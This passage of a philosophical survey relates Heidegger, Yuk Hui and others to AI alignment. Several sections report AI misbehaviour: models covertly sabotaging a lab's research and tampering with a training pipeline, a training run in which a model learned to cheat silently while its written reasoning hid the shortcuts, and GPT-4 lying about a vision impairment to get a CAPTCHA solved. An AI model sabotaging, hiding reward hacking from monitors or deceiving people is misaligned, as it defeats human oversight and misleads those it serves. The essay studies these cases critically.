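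His rule about irreversible decisions adds something, since it would forbid some uses of AI, but it is hard to apply. Checking each of the 2,000 steps for 30 seconds would take the manager almost 17 hours. If she checks only the irreversible ones, someone has to train the agent to recognise them and wait for her.

Shakeri also argues that AI systems cannot challenge their objectives because nothing matters to them, so they can "only ever optimize the objectives they are given". But Anthropic has found transcripts in which models covertly sabotaged an AI laboratory's research when they objected to the experiment. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro tampered with a training pipeline. Shakeri could reply that the models were not really objecting and that training had produced an imitation of objecting. That may be true, but the experiment is ruined either way. Anthropic's researchers also try to establish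 what a model appeared to believe, a question that does not arise with a hammer. A model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that sees the harm and goes ahead.

Heidegger might have objected to Shakeri's solution. Shakeri draws on Heidegger's later work to describe the problem, but his solution relies on the hammer example from *Being and Time* (1927). By the time Heidegger wrote about modern technology, he counted even an airliner as stock. Shakeri's solution is close to the instrumentalism that the later Heidegger found inadequate.

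### The penalty that reached the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model means to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Mikulik and colleagues, 2025) recommended this monitoring but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. The same year, OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the content of this reasoning, because it had found that a model trained not to think about cheating may keep misbehaving and hide its intent.

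Google later did this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), on LessWrong, quotes the details from Google's longer report. The run was small and did not feed into any product. During training, cheating-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

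If those signs are proportional to the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number the model left unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. The number it mentioned fell only from 888 to about 801. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that cheating had dropped by more than half when it had increased.

Engineers can use Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target, to explain why a model stops mentioning its cheating when training penalises such mentions. Suppose an honest solution earns 6 points, a shortcut earns 10, and reasoning that mentions a shortcut loses 5. Cheating openly then earns 5, honesty earns 6 and cheating silently earns 10, so training will favour silent cheating. The explanation also implies that without the penalty on reasoning, training would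 not have pushed the model towards silence. In a comparable run, after Google had stopped the penalty from reaching the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

A Heideggerian would say that the reasoning disclosed something about the model until the trainers required it to take an acceptable form, and that it then concealed whatever didn't fit. This describes what happened well, and Shakeri makes the general point that every way of revealing things also hides something. But unlike the engineers' explanation, it doesn't distinguish the two runs. Google recorded the reasoning in both, searched it for key terms and used the results to improve its methods, so on Heidegger's account the reasoning was stock both times, even though it became less revealing in only one run.

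The Heideggerian reading may predict more about engineers than about models. Anyone who accepts it will expect engineers to respond to each unreliable measure by adding another, and there is some evidence that they do. Cheng remarks that Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control over its written reasoning, which nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark for that ability did not exist yet. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, and that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. Developers now monitor the written reasoning they use to monitor models. Engineers could have predicted this too, though they would consider it maintenance.

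*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. After the Google run, an engineer will want to know whether the testers looked at what the models did or what they wrote.

The two readings lead to nearly the same advice about the penalty. Google and OpenAI deliberately avoid optimising the written reasoning so that it stays useful for monitoring. A Heideggerian would notice that this still treats the reasoning as a resource to be kept ready for use. He would also recommend asking whether to build a system at all if its honesty depends on surveillance. An engineer could ask that too, but the task of closing a gap doesn't prompt her to.

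### Stepping back

Engineers can fairly complain that the objection offers no procedure. The claim that values are appearing as stock does little to help a team that has to decide on Friday whether to release a model.

Iain Thomson, in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), suggests how a Heideggerian might answer. When Heidegger returned to teaching in 1951, he told his students that the most thought-provoking thing was that people were still not thinking. Thomson points out that the German word for "thought-provoking" here, *bedenklich*, ordinarily means worrying or alarming. He thinks alarming technologies also give people something important to think about. They can recognise it only by stepping back, "at least briefly", from the demand to bring the technology under control before it is too late. On this view, the lack of a procedure is deliberate, because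 the hurry to have one is part of what people need to examine.

Laboratories racing one another can step back for a short time but perhaps not for a long one, so it matters how long "briefly" is. Shakeri is more practical. He wants data science students to find out who collected a dataset and on what assumptions, and to study cases where the mistake was to optimise at all, such as a medical program that cuts costs by refusing expensive patients. An engineer will object that cost was the wrong target. Still, a student taught this way might refuse to build the program, as Weizenbaum would have wished.

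Engineers can also reply that they do doubt their targets. A system can assign a probability of 60% to one reading of an instruction and 40% to another, and ask which is meant before it acts. Shakeri answers that such a system can report how uncertain it is within its framework, but not whether that framework suits the matter at hand.

That may be true of the system, but engineers can still ask whether calculation is the right approach. Shakeri himself cites researchers on algorithmic fairness who asked this from inside the field and turned from formulas to other remedies, such as a right to have a person review the decision, or giving affected communities a part in the design. He calls such work marginal, but that supports only the claim that engineers seldom doubt calculation, which is much weaker than the claim that engineering has no room for the doubt.

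### If nobody is left

The reply that should trouble a Heideggerian most is that anyone who wants to keep alternatives to enframing open has a strong reason to prevent human extinction. Heidegger thought that revealing needs human beings. If a machine killed everyone, enframing would end, but so would every other way a river can appear, including the way it appears in a hymn to the Rhine.

Thomson nearly grants the premise. In a note on Heidegger's idea of thinking, he writes that the horizon of time and history can never close as long as any Dasein (Heidegger's word for the kind of being that people are) exists. The horizon could presumably close, then, if no Dasein remained.

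Heidegger gave his own answer in his 1955 speech at Messkirch, where he said that a far greater danger than a third world war threatened precisely when the danger of that war was gone. He meant that people might survive but lose the capacity for reflection that made them human. A Heideggerian can therefore agree that survival is necessary but argue that it is not enough, and that people who pursue only survival may give up what they wanted to survive for.

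This doesn't settle which danger to deal with first. Heidegger thought people could recover from enframing, which they can't do from extinction, so by his own reasoning extinction looks more urgent. The exception would be a form of enframing that nobody could ever leave. A perfectly aligned system that kept the whole world as content as the residents of the care home might be one, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk would cover it if it permanently curtailed what people could become. Setting priorities would then require judging how likely that future is compared with extinction, which Heidegger doesn't help us estimate.

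## 2016–2026: Yuk Hui on cosmotechnics, recursivity and the singularity

Heidegger thought that modern technology had grown out of European philosophy and would spread across the world. In 1964 he wrote that world civilisation would from then on be based on Western European thought. Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, largely agrees that this has happened, but he doesn't think it has to continue. He asks whether people who start from other traditions could build different technologies.

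Hui studied computer engineering in Hong Kong, then took a doctorate in London under Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher of technology, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Yuk Hui Publishes New Book Kant Machine*. His account of AI is probably the fullest by any continental philosopher now writing. It covers the singularity, the point after which machines would develop too fast for people to control or foresee.

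### The cook's knife

In *The Question Concerning Technology In China*, Hui (2016) uses the term cosmotechnics for the way each culture's technology joins a picture of the cosmos to a moral order. He grants that technology is universal in the sense that all peoples use tools to extend their bodies and memories, but he argues that what people make, and what they count as using it well, depends on how they think the world is ordered. On this view, there is no single technology that Europeans happened to develop first. In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, Hui (2017) describes globalisation as a process that turned one region's way of knowing into everybody's.

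His Chinese example is the pair Dao and Qi. Dao is the way things go and the way people ought to follow. Qi means a vessel or tool, and is a different word from the qi that means breath or energy. Hui holds that the relation between Dao and Qi characterises "the thinking of technics in China".

He illustrates it with a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic. A poor cook, who hacks at the bones of an ox, needs a new knife every month, and a good cook, who cuts, needs one every year. Cook Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years, because he guides the blade through the gaps between the joints. Ding says that he cares about the Dao, which goes beyond skill, and the lord who watches him says he has learned how to live. Hui stresses that Ding's skill and his way of living follow the same order, though Ellul could reply that Ding has just found the one best means of cutting up an ox.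 Hui thinks that Chinese reformers broke the connection between skill and way of living in the nineteenth century, when they tried to import Western ships and guns and keep Chinese thought unchanged.

Hui takes from Heidegger the idea that technology is a way of relating to the world, and he accepts enframing as a description of its modern form. But he rejects Heidegger's assumption that Greek craft and modern technology are the only kinds worth distinguishing. Other philosophers soon took up the term cosmotechnics, including Vaccari, who criticized Silicon Valley in a 2020 *Angelaki* special issue on the subject.

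A critic can fairly ask whose Dao Hui means, since the timeline at the front of his book includes Mozi, Zhuangzi and Xunzi, who disagreed about technology. Mozi's followers built defences against sieges and judged practices by their benefits. In the *Zhuangzi*, a gardener refuses a water-lifting device because people who use machines acquire a machine's heart. Xunzi told people to stop admiring heaven and make use of it. Lee (2026), in *The Thinking Machine*, raises a related worry about AI, that appeals to national or cultural values treat divided communities as if they agreed.

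Hui has a partial reply. In a 2019 interview with the media theorist Geert Lovink, he said that epochs, as well as cultures, have their own ways of thinking about technology, so China may have had several. He also doesn't claim that China follows one of them today. In *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries* (2025), he writes that East and West are developing the same technology, for domination. This clears him of nationalism, but he still has to explain what makes thinkers as different as Mozi and Zhuangzi part of one tradition.

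### From the clock to the learning machine

Hui's book *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019) is about how machines came to resemble living things. Recursivity is his term for a process that returns to itself in order to determine itself, absorbing chance events (contingency) as it does so. He compares it to a spiral, because each turn differs from the last. The history runs roughly as follows:

1. In a clock, each wheel pushes the next. If one gear breaks, the clock stops.
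2. Kant, in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), contrasted machines with organisms, whose parts maintain one another. Hui's example, in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*, is a spider that loses two legs, regains its balance and walks on.
3. Kant also described reflective judgement, which starts from a particular case and looks for a rule. A doctor who recognises measles applies a rule she already has, but a doctor facing a new disease has to find out what the patients have in common.
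4. Hegel made a similar movement the pattern of all thought. The mind meets something foreign, finds reason in it and returns to itself changed.
5. In the 1940s Norbert Wiener and others built machines that used information about their own results to correct themselves. Hui thinks that this feedback gave machines a simple kind of reflection, so Kant's contrast no longer separates them from organisms.
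6. Learning machines go further and use chance events to revise their own way of working.

*Hegel and AGI* (Frisch 2022), a bachelor's thesis on Hui, uses a thermostat as an example of feedback. Suppose the owner sets it to 20 degrees, the room is at 14, and the heater closes half the gap every ten minutes. The room warms to 17, then 18.5, then 19.25. If someone opens a window and the temperature falls, the heater starts closing the gap again, but the accident doesn't change how it responds in the future.

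Suppose someone opens the window at seven every morning and the room loses 4 degrees. A learning thermostat starts by predicting no loss, and each day moves its prediction halfway towards the actual loss. It predicts a loss of 2 degrees after Monday, 3 after Tuesday and 3.5 after Wednesday. On Thursday it therefore turns up the heat before seven, and the accident of the open window has become part of how the machine works.

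Lee objects that Hui uses "recursivity" for too many different things. A mathematician defines the factorial of 4 as 4 times the factorial of 3, and so on down. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off in response. A training program adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, while the finished language model predicts each word from the words before it, usually without changing those numbers. All of these involve some kind of return, but Lee argues that treating them as the same thing makes AI look more autonomous than it is and hides the engineers, workers and companies who direct it.

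Lee's other objection is that no amount of looping gives a machine authority over its own standard. Kant compared a being driven entirely by earlier causes to a turnspit, which turns by itself once someone has wound it up. The learning thermostat may learn a lot about windows, but it never evaluates whether 20 degrees is the right temperature.

This seems correct but not reassuring. Feedback corrects a machine's mistakes about how to reach its goal, so if the goal itself is wrong, better feedback makes the machine better at reaching it. An Urbanomic essay on AI ethics and the Chinese philosopher Mou Zongsan traces the orthogonality thesis back to Wiener, who warned that a machine set to play for victory will achieve it and disregard everything else.

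### Two kinds of loop

Writers on AI use "recursive" more narrowly than Hui uses "recursivity". Good described an intelligence explosion in which each machine designs a better one, a process later writers call recursive self-improvement.

| | Hui's recursivity | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **What loops** | A process in a mind, an organism or a machine that returns to itself and takes in chance events | A machine's skill at designing machines |
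| **What limits it** | In machines, standards that come from outside and a grasp of form without content | How hard the next improvement is to find, and the supply of chips, energy and time |
| **What it leads to** | One system that absorbs everything outside it, or many that develop differently | Machines far more capable than people, or a levelling off |

The thermostat's loop shrinks the gap between the actual and target temperatures, whereas an intelligence explosion needs a loop in which each gain leads to a larger one. Suppose a machine's first redesign adds 10 points to its skill at designing machines. If each gain leads to another that is half as large, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If each leads to another that is one and a half times as large, the gains run 10, 15, 22.5 and 33.75, and their total passes 80 at the fourth step. Both processes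 are recursive in Hui's sense, so his concept gives no basis for predicting which will occur.

Hui does connect the two ideas. *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (Hui, 2023) argues that a linear machine could never speed up its reasoning exponentially without a radical hardware upgrade. Hui also thought that machines could move towards the singularity only by dealing with content, and that their reflection was still purely formal. He took their need for people to tell right answers from wrong ones as a sign of this. Machines now depend less on people for that, because a system that writes proofs in Lean can learn from a program that checks them. By March 2026, Hui expected that generative AI would soon produce more knowledge than people can.

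Hui uses "singularity" in a second sense. As Frisch explains it, he fears a point at which one worldwide technical system has unified all thinking and people can no longer understand how it produces knowledge. The two events could happen separately. If everyone relied on the same few recommendation programs, the world might approach Hui's singularity without any machine that could design a better machine. An intelligence explosion could also begin in a single laboratory while people elsewhere still thought in very different ways.

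### The end times

Eschatology is the part of theology concerned with the end of the world. In the 2023 essay, Hui asks why people fear AI so much when few of them now worry that cars or aeroplanes will slip out of control. His answer, put in steps, is:

1. Western thinkers inherited from the Bible a picture of history heading towards a final event. The philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that modern philosophies of history kept this picture in secular form.
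2. People still imagine machines as clockwork imitations of human beings, so they experience each new ability as a loss of their own territory.
3. Technology companies keep announcing the end of one job or another, and then build machines to replace the workers.
4. Both enthusiasts and pessimists therefore expect an apocalyptic end, and neither group learns much about the machines.

Three months after an open letter asked laboratories to pause AI development, Hui recommended that people suspend their stereotypes about machines instead.

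The third step has a good deal of truth in it, but the essay never discusses the argument that a capable machine would seek power as a means to almost any goal. That argument doesn't depend on the machine imitating people or on a belief that history has an end. Hui even cites Hans Blumenberg, whose objection to Löwith could be used against Hui. Blumenberg argued that modern ideas are more than theology in disguise, and that treating them so denies them their own legitimacy. Forecasts of AI catastrophe should likewise be treated as more than disguised theology, however much they owe to the Book of Revelation.

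The comparison with cars is weak by Hui's own account, since he insists that AI is a new kind of machine that revises itself, and a car doesn't look for ways around restrictions. Another of his comparisons would suit writers on existential risk better. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson described an alcoholic who takes each drink because the last one did no harm, and who may stop only after hitting bottom. Hui asks whether modern people can change direction before they too hit bottom, which they would have to do if the danger were extinction, because nobody would be left to recover.

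In the 2025 essay, Hui treats the singularity as a political programme. Neoreactionaries, members of the anti-democratic movement around Nick Land and the blogger Curtis Yarvin, look forward to machines that become conscious, surpass people and take over the planning once done through politics. Hui is right that some people want this, but most people who warn about AI want to prevent it.

Hui (2026), in *The University Within the Limits of Automated Knowledge*, returns to Kant, who complained in 1798 that the public wanted magic from theologians, lawyers and doctors. People asked how to get into heaven after living as scoundrels, or how to stay healthy after abusing their bodies. Hui finds the same wish in today's promises of a singularity and immortality. e-flux's *Issue 161* (2026) gives his view of the university as a place where people argue over knowledge and reason. If machines do take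 over the production of knowledge, he thinks people should not compete with them, just as they would not try to outrun a speeding car, but should cultivate the knowledge of how to live well together. This advice is sensible if the machines are safe, but writers on AI risk worry that they will harm people.

### Hegel's system and Negarestani's

Hui's fear of a single worldwide system comes partly from his reading of Hegel. According to Frisch, Hui reads Hegel as turning every chance event into a necessary step in reason's development, until nothing remained outside it. Hui thinks cybernetics built this logic into machines. He therefore wants to break up the technical system so that other ways of thinking can shape technology.

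Hui calls such a system closed, which is puzzling because it keeps taking in new events. Perhaps he is best read as saying that its standard is closed. The learning thermostat takes in anything that helps it keep the room at 20 degrees, but nothing it takes in can change that target. On this reading, Hui's complaint about Hegel is close to the alignment problem, because the more such a system absorbs, the less remains outside to correct it.

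Frisch disputes Hui's reading of Hegel. He cites the philosopher Karen Ng, who holds that the idea of life is fundamental to Hegel's system, which makes Hegel's logic more open than Hui allows. He also draws on the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani, whose *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) uses Hegel to argue that the singularity is a confusion.

Negarestani thinks of a mind as a set of functions that thinkers perform together, by recognising one another and correcting one another's concepts. Hegel called this shared mind *Geist*, or spirit. If Negarestani is right, these functions don't in principle depend on a human body, and people who try to build general intelligence are finding out what having a mind requires. He thinks those who expect it to replace humanity have confused what any mind needs with what happens to be true of human beings or of present machines. He disagrees sharply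 with Land, who thinks people can only wait for whatever exceeds them. *Une finitude inhumaine* quotes Negarestani as writing in 2025 that people should force it to become "shareable, testable, revisable".

This is a good answer to anyone who regards superintelligence as the destiny of reason. It helps less with the danger, because a machine that never exchanged reasons with anybody might not have a mind by Negarestani's standard but could still take over a power grid.

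### The Kant test

*Kant Machine* (Hui, 2026) has a section on AI alignment. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam, Hui considers alignment the wrong question, because norms differ between cultures and even within one country, and because a machine always follows rules that someone else has imposed. Roome (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes his proposal for a "Kant test" of whether a machine can be moral in Kant's sense, by giving itself a moral law, rather than whether it can pass for a person in conversation, as in Turing's test. Hui thinks machines cannot be moral in this sense, and concludes that people must not hand over their judgement, whether to weapons that select targets or to chatbots that tell users what they want to hear.

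An engineer can accept all of this and still need alignment. A program that repairs software would fail the Kant test, but its owner would still want it not to alter the failing software tests. The variety of norms is a serious problem when people disagree about what a machine should say on a topic such as abortion, but much less of a problem when the question is whether the machine should kill everyone.

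Hui's point is stronger as a question about who sets the rules, and here Lee agrees with him that alignment is political. Roome, writing from practical theology, admires the book but thinks it treats moral reasoning as almost entirely the work of one rational mind. He is more worried about an overworked chaplain or teacher who lets a fluent AI system make the hard decisions and so never develops the judgement that Hui wants to protect.

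### What a designer could do with it

In an interview reprinted by the P2P Foundation, Nathan Gardels asked Hui what a Chinese cosmotechnics would look like, since its main results so far seemed to be gene-edited babies and the surveillance state. Hui answered that a better algorithm for China's social credit system, or better 5G, would only add to the existing single technological culture. He thought the deeper question was whether Chinese thought could give rise to a new framework for what the West calls progress, but he did not describe one.

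In 2019 Hui wondered whether Huawei, which American sanctions were cutting off from Google's software, would build its own operating system or just "another version of Android coded in Chinese". Huawei has since built a system that doesn't run Android apps, and its customers use it for much the same shopping and messaging as before. By Hui's standard that probably isn't a different cosmotechnics, but it is hard to say what a programmer should have done instead. Architects have a similar difficulty. Perera and Koh (2024), in *Placing Technology*, find that Hui's work has strong implications for architecture but note that he has rarely addressed it directly.

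Hui's most usable advice is that technology should develop what its users are able to do, an idea he links to the economist Amartya Sen. A school could apply this advice without drawing on his theory of cosmotechnics. It could judge a tutoring program by comparing what pupils can do after a year with the program and after a year without it, instead of counting the hours they spend using it.

Hui's call to fragment the technical system is harder to turn into policy, because somebody would have to carry it out. *Yuk Hui, 'Machine and Sovereignty'*, a review of his 2024 book on the subject, argues that problems about the power of nation-states persist in his approach. Technodiversity, as Hui calls the variety he wants, might make AI safer in one respect, since systems built on different principles would be less likely to fail in the same way. But it might also make AI more dangerous, because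 in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman the danger can grow with the number of teams. A dozen cultures each building their own AI would still be racing unless they agreed on limits, and Hui considers it an illusion that today's imperial powers will work out their differences together.

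## 2018–2026: Attempts to connect the two traditions

Weizenbaum and Agre brought continental philosophy into computer science before alignment was a research field. Since 2018 a few writers have applied it to alignment, drawing on Husserl, Heidegger, Foucault and Gadamer. They seem to have worked largely alone, and the most recent, writing in 2026, cites none of the others.

### Worley and the objects of thought

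Gordon Worley learned about existential risk from Bostrom and Yudkowsky in the early 2000s, according to PhilPeople's *G Gordon Worley III*, and later founded the Phenomenological AI Safety Research Institute. He placed himself closer to Husserl, Hegel and Sartre than to Hume and Russell. In February 2018 he completed a formal statement of the alignment problem, which he summarised in *Prioritization Consequences of "Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem"* (Worley, 2018).

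Worley began with decision theory. Suppose a person H and an AI A each give every option a number for how much they want it. His first definition counts A as aligned with H if, for any two options x and y,

U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

He then dropped the numbers and kept only a rough ordering, because people's preferences are often inconsistent. Drawing on phenomenology, he next objected that the definition assumes A and H are ranking the same things, although each can rank only what appears in its own thought. Husserl called an object of thought, as someone experiences it, a noema. If a care robot and a patient both consider whether the patient should go to bed, the patient may be thinking of a lonely evening and the robot of a time and a room.

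Worley's final definition therefore has two conditions. The AI must prefer what it believes the person prefers, and what the person believes the AI prefers must match the person's own preferences. The first condition alone would allow an AI with a very crude picture of the person to count as aligned, and the second alone would allow one that behaved well while people were watching. He used the two conditions to sort existing research into work on learning people's values and work on checking that a machine shares them.

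The phenomenology contributes the observation that the two sides don't share a list of options. But Worley also assumed that any AI worthy of the name would be conscious. His definition doesn't need this assumption, since both conditions still make sense if "noemata" is replaced by "internal representations". In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2018), published that July, he advised researchers to limit their assumptions. He expected most outcomes to be close to complete success or catastrophe, so he thought it worse to pursue a research programme that unexpectedly fails than to ignore one that would have worked. Jonas likewise gave the bad forecast more weight. Worley's advice to limit assumptions also counts against building a theory on machine consciousness.

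Worley wrote his first definition in symbols, so a reader can find mistakes in it. It requires the AI, A, to value x no more than y (x ≤ y) whenever the person, H, does. A machine indifferent to everything values every option equally, so it never breaks this rule and counts as aligned with everybody. Worley also wanted the AI to be free to choose where the person has no preference, but if H values x and y equally, the rule applies in both directions and A must value them equally too. Replacing ≤ with < on both sides corrects both mistakes.

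Few people seem to have taken up the idea. Worley's summary for effective altruists has a score of two. One reader was sceptical of his views on consciousness but withheld judgement because they had not yet read the arguments.

### One sentence about Heidegger

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, and Vafa Ghazavi cite Heidegger in a chapter that asks whether technology is neutral. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, answer that no large-scale technology is, because each makes some outcomes more likely and others less so. Their best-known example comes from Langdon Winner, who wrote that Robert Moses built low bridges in New York that kept buses from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods away from wealthier public spaces. (Historians have disputed the story, but the general point doesn't depend on it.)

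Gabriel and Ghazavi mention Heidegger in only half a sentence of their chapter. They write that even if he is right that technology draws out possibilities that are hard to foresee, some foresight is possible, so designers are still responsible for what they make. Their argument would be just as strong without the reference to him. The reference also treats enframing as a limit on prediction, although an engineer who foresaw every effect of a dam could still see the river only as a resource. The chapter relies much more on Winner, who drew on Ellul, so some continental criticism did reach it second-hand.

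Gabriel and Ghazavi point out that alignment researchers mostly imagine one person instructing one machine. They call for "social value alignment", in which the people a system affects endorse its principles. They also want designers to ask early on whether to build a technology at all, and they argue that anyone affected has a right to take part in the discussion.

That is close to Habermas's theory of valid norms, but they rely on the American philosopher John Rawls and on Mill, and don't cite Habermas. The choice could matter in practice. Suppose Catholics and atheists agree, for different reasons, that a chatbot should never encourage suicide. Rawls thought such agreement could be enough for a stable political order, while Habermas wanted people to reach reasons they could share. If a dying patient then asks the chatbot about assisted dying where it is legal, the two groups' agreement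 may not settle how it should answer.

### Foucault and "mutual alignment"

In *ChatGPT*, D'Amato (2024) asks whether the program is a subject in Foucault's sense. Foucault thought that institutions such as prisons shape people into subjects, but that people can also resist and remake themselves. D'Amato finds that ChatGPT speaks and can act. In a safety test, for example, GPT-4 used an odd-jobs website to hire a worker to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment.

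ChatGPT will say that such a lie is generally unethical. D'Amato calls this gap "artificial hypocrisy" and argues that it arises because ChatGPT's design does not connect what it has learned about ethics to the constraints on its behaviour. D'Amato concludes that ChatGPT is not a subject, since it repeats established patterns and cannot revise its values. OpenAI also trains it to deny having any experience of its own.

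D'Amato wants to build an AI that could dispute norms with people instead of having them imposed on it. The AI would need to care for itself as an embodied being, direct itself at the world through a body, imagine, and reflect on its own conduct. People might have to adjust too, so D'Amato calls this mutual alignment. D'Amato's reason for wanting such an AI is that a machine designed purely as a tool can't take responsibility for anything. If a partly automated car speeds on a wet road and kills its driver, some people will blame everyone involved and others will blame no one.

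This changes the alignment problem more than Worley or Gabriel and Ghazavi do, but it is also riskier. D'Amato's machine, like those Wright and Sparks propose, would be harder to control, because the ability to resist is what makes it a subject. D'Amato wrote that resistance was unthinkable in the language models of the time. Models have since secretly sabotaged experiments they appeared to object to. D'Amato could say that they were only imitating resistance, but a researcher would still learn little about a model's aims from secret sabotage, and negotiation requires at least that the model state its objection openly. Nobody commented when D'Amato announced the paper to effective altruists.

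Michael Cannon, who had joined Vincent Müller in criticising the argument from orthogonality, uses phenomenology in a less alarming way. His *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* treats alignment as a problem of relevance. Enactivists, many of whom draw on Merleau-Ponty, hold that living things make sense of the world by acting in it. A machine that wipes out humanity to solve climate change has missed what any person would consider relevant. Dreyfus thought that machines without a sense of relevance would fail at chess and translation, whereas Cannon worries that they could succeed at the wrong thing.

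### Her father's car

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026), by an engineer at Harvard, makes the fullest use of hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. It starts from the fact that developers train models to follow written principles such as "avoid harm".

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father has dementia and still drives, and asks how to disable his car without his noticing. Disabling it would protect him and the neighbours' children, but it would also deceive him and take away a freedom he may still have a right to. She could also be lying, and the car might belong to a husband she wants to keep at home. The principle "avoid harm" doesn't settle whose harm counts, whether being deceived is a harm, or how sure the chatbot should be of her story. Its developers could add "respect people's independence", but then someone has to weigh the two principles, and a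 rule for weighing them would need interpreting as well.

Gadamer thought that people come to understand a rule partly by applying it, as a judge works out what a statute requires partly by deciding cases under it. He also used the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader understands each part of a text through an idea of the whole, and corrects that idea as they read more. Someone who takes "harm" to mean injury will find the woman's request easy to grant. Once they consider how humiliated her father would be if he found out, they may decide that harm includes more than injury, and see earlier cases differently. Razeghi thinks the same happens within a conversation. If the woman mentions in her third message that her father passed a driving test last week, the chatbot has to reinterpret her first message.

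Razeghi relies on a 2025 study by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, who examined the pairs of answers that annotators compare for training. They sorted the pairs into three groups: those where the relevant principles favour the same answer, those where the principles conflict, and those where no principle decides. A large share fell into the second and third groups. Annotators sometimes disagreed even in the first group, which Razeghi attributes to their misreading or ignoring the principles.

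For the question about the car, one answer might explain how to disconnect the battery, which is helpful, and the other might refuse, which respects the father's independence. If the annotator prefers the explanation, the training data record that choice but not the principle behind it. A company can therefore publish admirable principles while its annotators' unexplained choices determine what the model does, which Buyl and colleagues call "alignment-washing". Razeghi proposes that annotators or models record their reasons, as judges do in written opinions, so that others can criticise them and later decisions can build on them.

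Razeghi also draws a conclusion about testing. The chatbot might do something that neither answer did, such as asking whether a doctor has told the father to stop driving. Testers who score a fixed set of answers can't learn how often it would do this. Let R_gen be the average loss (a score for how bad an answer is) on answers the model writes itself, and R_disc the average loss on the fixed answers. If every loss lies between 0 and L_max, then

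|R_gen − R_disc| ≤ 2 × L_max × TV(P, Q).

Here P is the probability of each question-answer pair when the model writes the answers, and Q is the probability when the dataset supplies them. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap.

Suppose a bad answer scores 1 and an acceptable one 0, and 10% of the dataset's answers are bad. The model gives the same mix of answers as the dataset 70% of the time. In the other 30%, it writes something the dataset doesn't contain, such as a lie for the woman to tell her father, so the distance is 0.3. If all the new answers are acceptable, the model's true failure rate is 7%, and if all are bad, it is 37%. The test result is 10% in both cases. Under Razeghi's formula, the gap between the test result and the true rate could be as large as 60 percentage points. When losses can't be negative,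 as here, the formula also holds without the factor of 2, which lowers the limit to 30 points.

None of this mathematics depends on Gadamer, and Razeghi grants that it doesn't model interpretation. It would also apply to a program that writes weather forecasts. Developers already test how models behave when the models write their own answers. The proposal to record reasons is more distinctive, although analytic philosophers of law could have suggested it too. In 1958 the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked whether a rule against vehicles in a park forbids roller skates.

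Gadamer argued that applying a principle changes how people understand it. If so, annotators who have judged fifty cases about elderly parents may mean something different by "harm" than they did in the first case. Labels from the beginning and end of a project would then follow different standards, even if the wording of the principles had not changed, and developers could check for this difference.

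### From Guardini to Anthropic

Continental criticism reached AI companies more directly through the Catholic Church. On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching) about AI. Anna Rowlands, a theologian who spoke at the launch, connects it to *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, in *Address by Anna Rowlands* (2026). Francis had criticised a "technocratic paradigm", which Rowlands describes as measuring people's worth by their utility. Horkheimer had made a similar criticism. Rowlands thinks Leo wants to overcome the same paradigm.

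Leo also quotes Romano Guardini's remark that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well". Rowlands thinks this diagnosis runs through the whole letter. Guardini, an Italian-born priest who taught in Germany, made the remark in *The End of the Modern World* (1950). Three years later he spoke in the Munich lecture series where Heidegger presented "The Question Concerning Technology".

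Rowlands accepts part of the instrumentalist view, since she thinks technologies can extend human freedom when they serve a clear good. But she denies that today's AI systems are mere tools, because they carry cultures and "bear moral architectures". She worries that a few wealthy companies control these systems, and wants people to be free not to use them at work or school. These concerns go beyond whether an AI system follows instructions to who holds power over it and who can refuse it.

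Chris Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) and later co-founded Anthropic, also spoke. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he admits that every leading laboratory, including his own, has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. These include commercial survival, rivalry between countries and pride. He asks for informed critics outside those incentives, and says that the question of what character an AI model should have belongs more to philosophy, religion and the humanities than to computer science. OSV News (2026) saw stark differences between the industry he described and what the pope had asked for.

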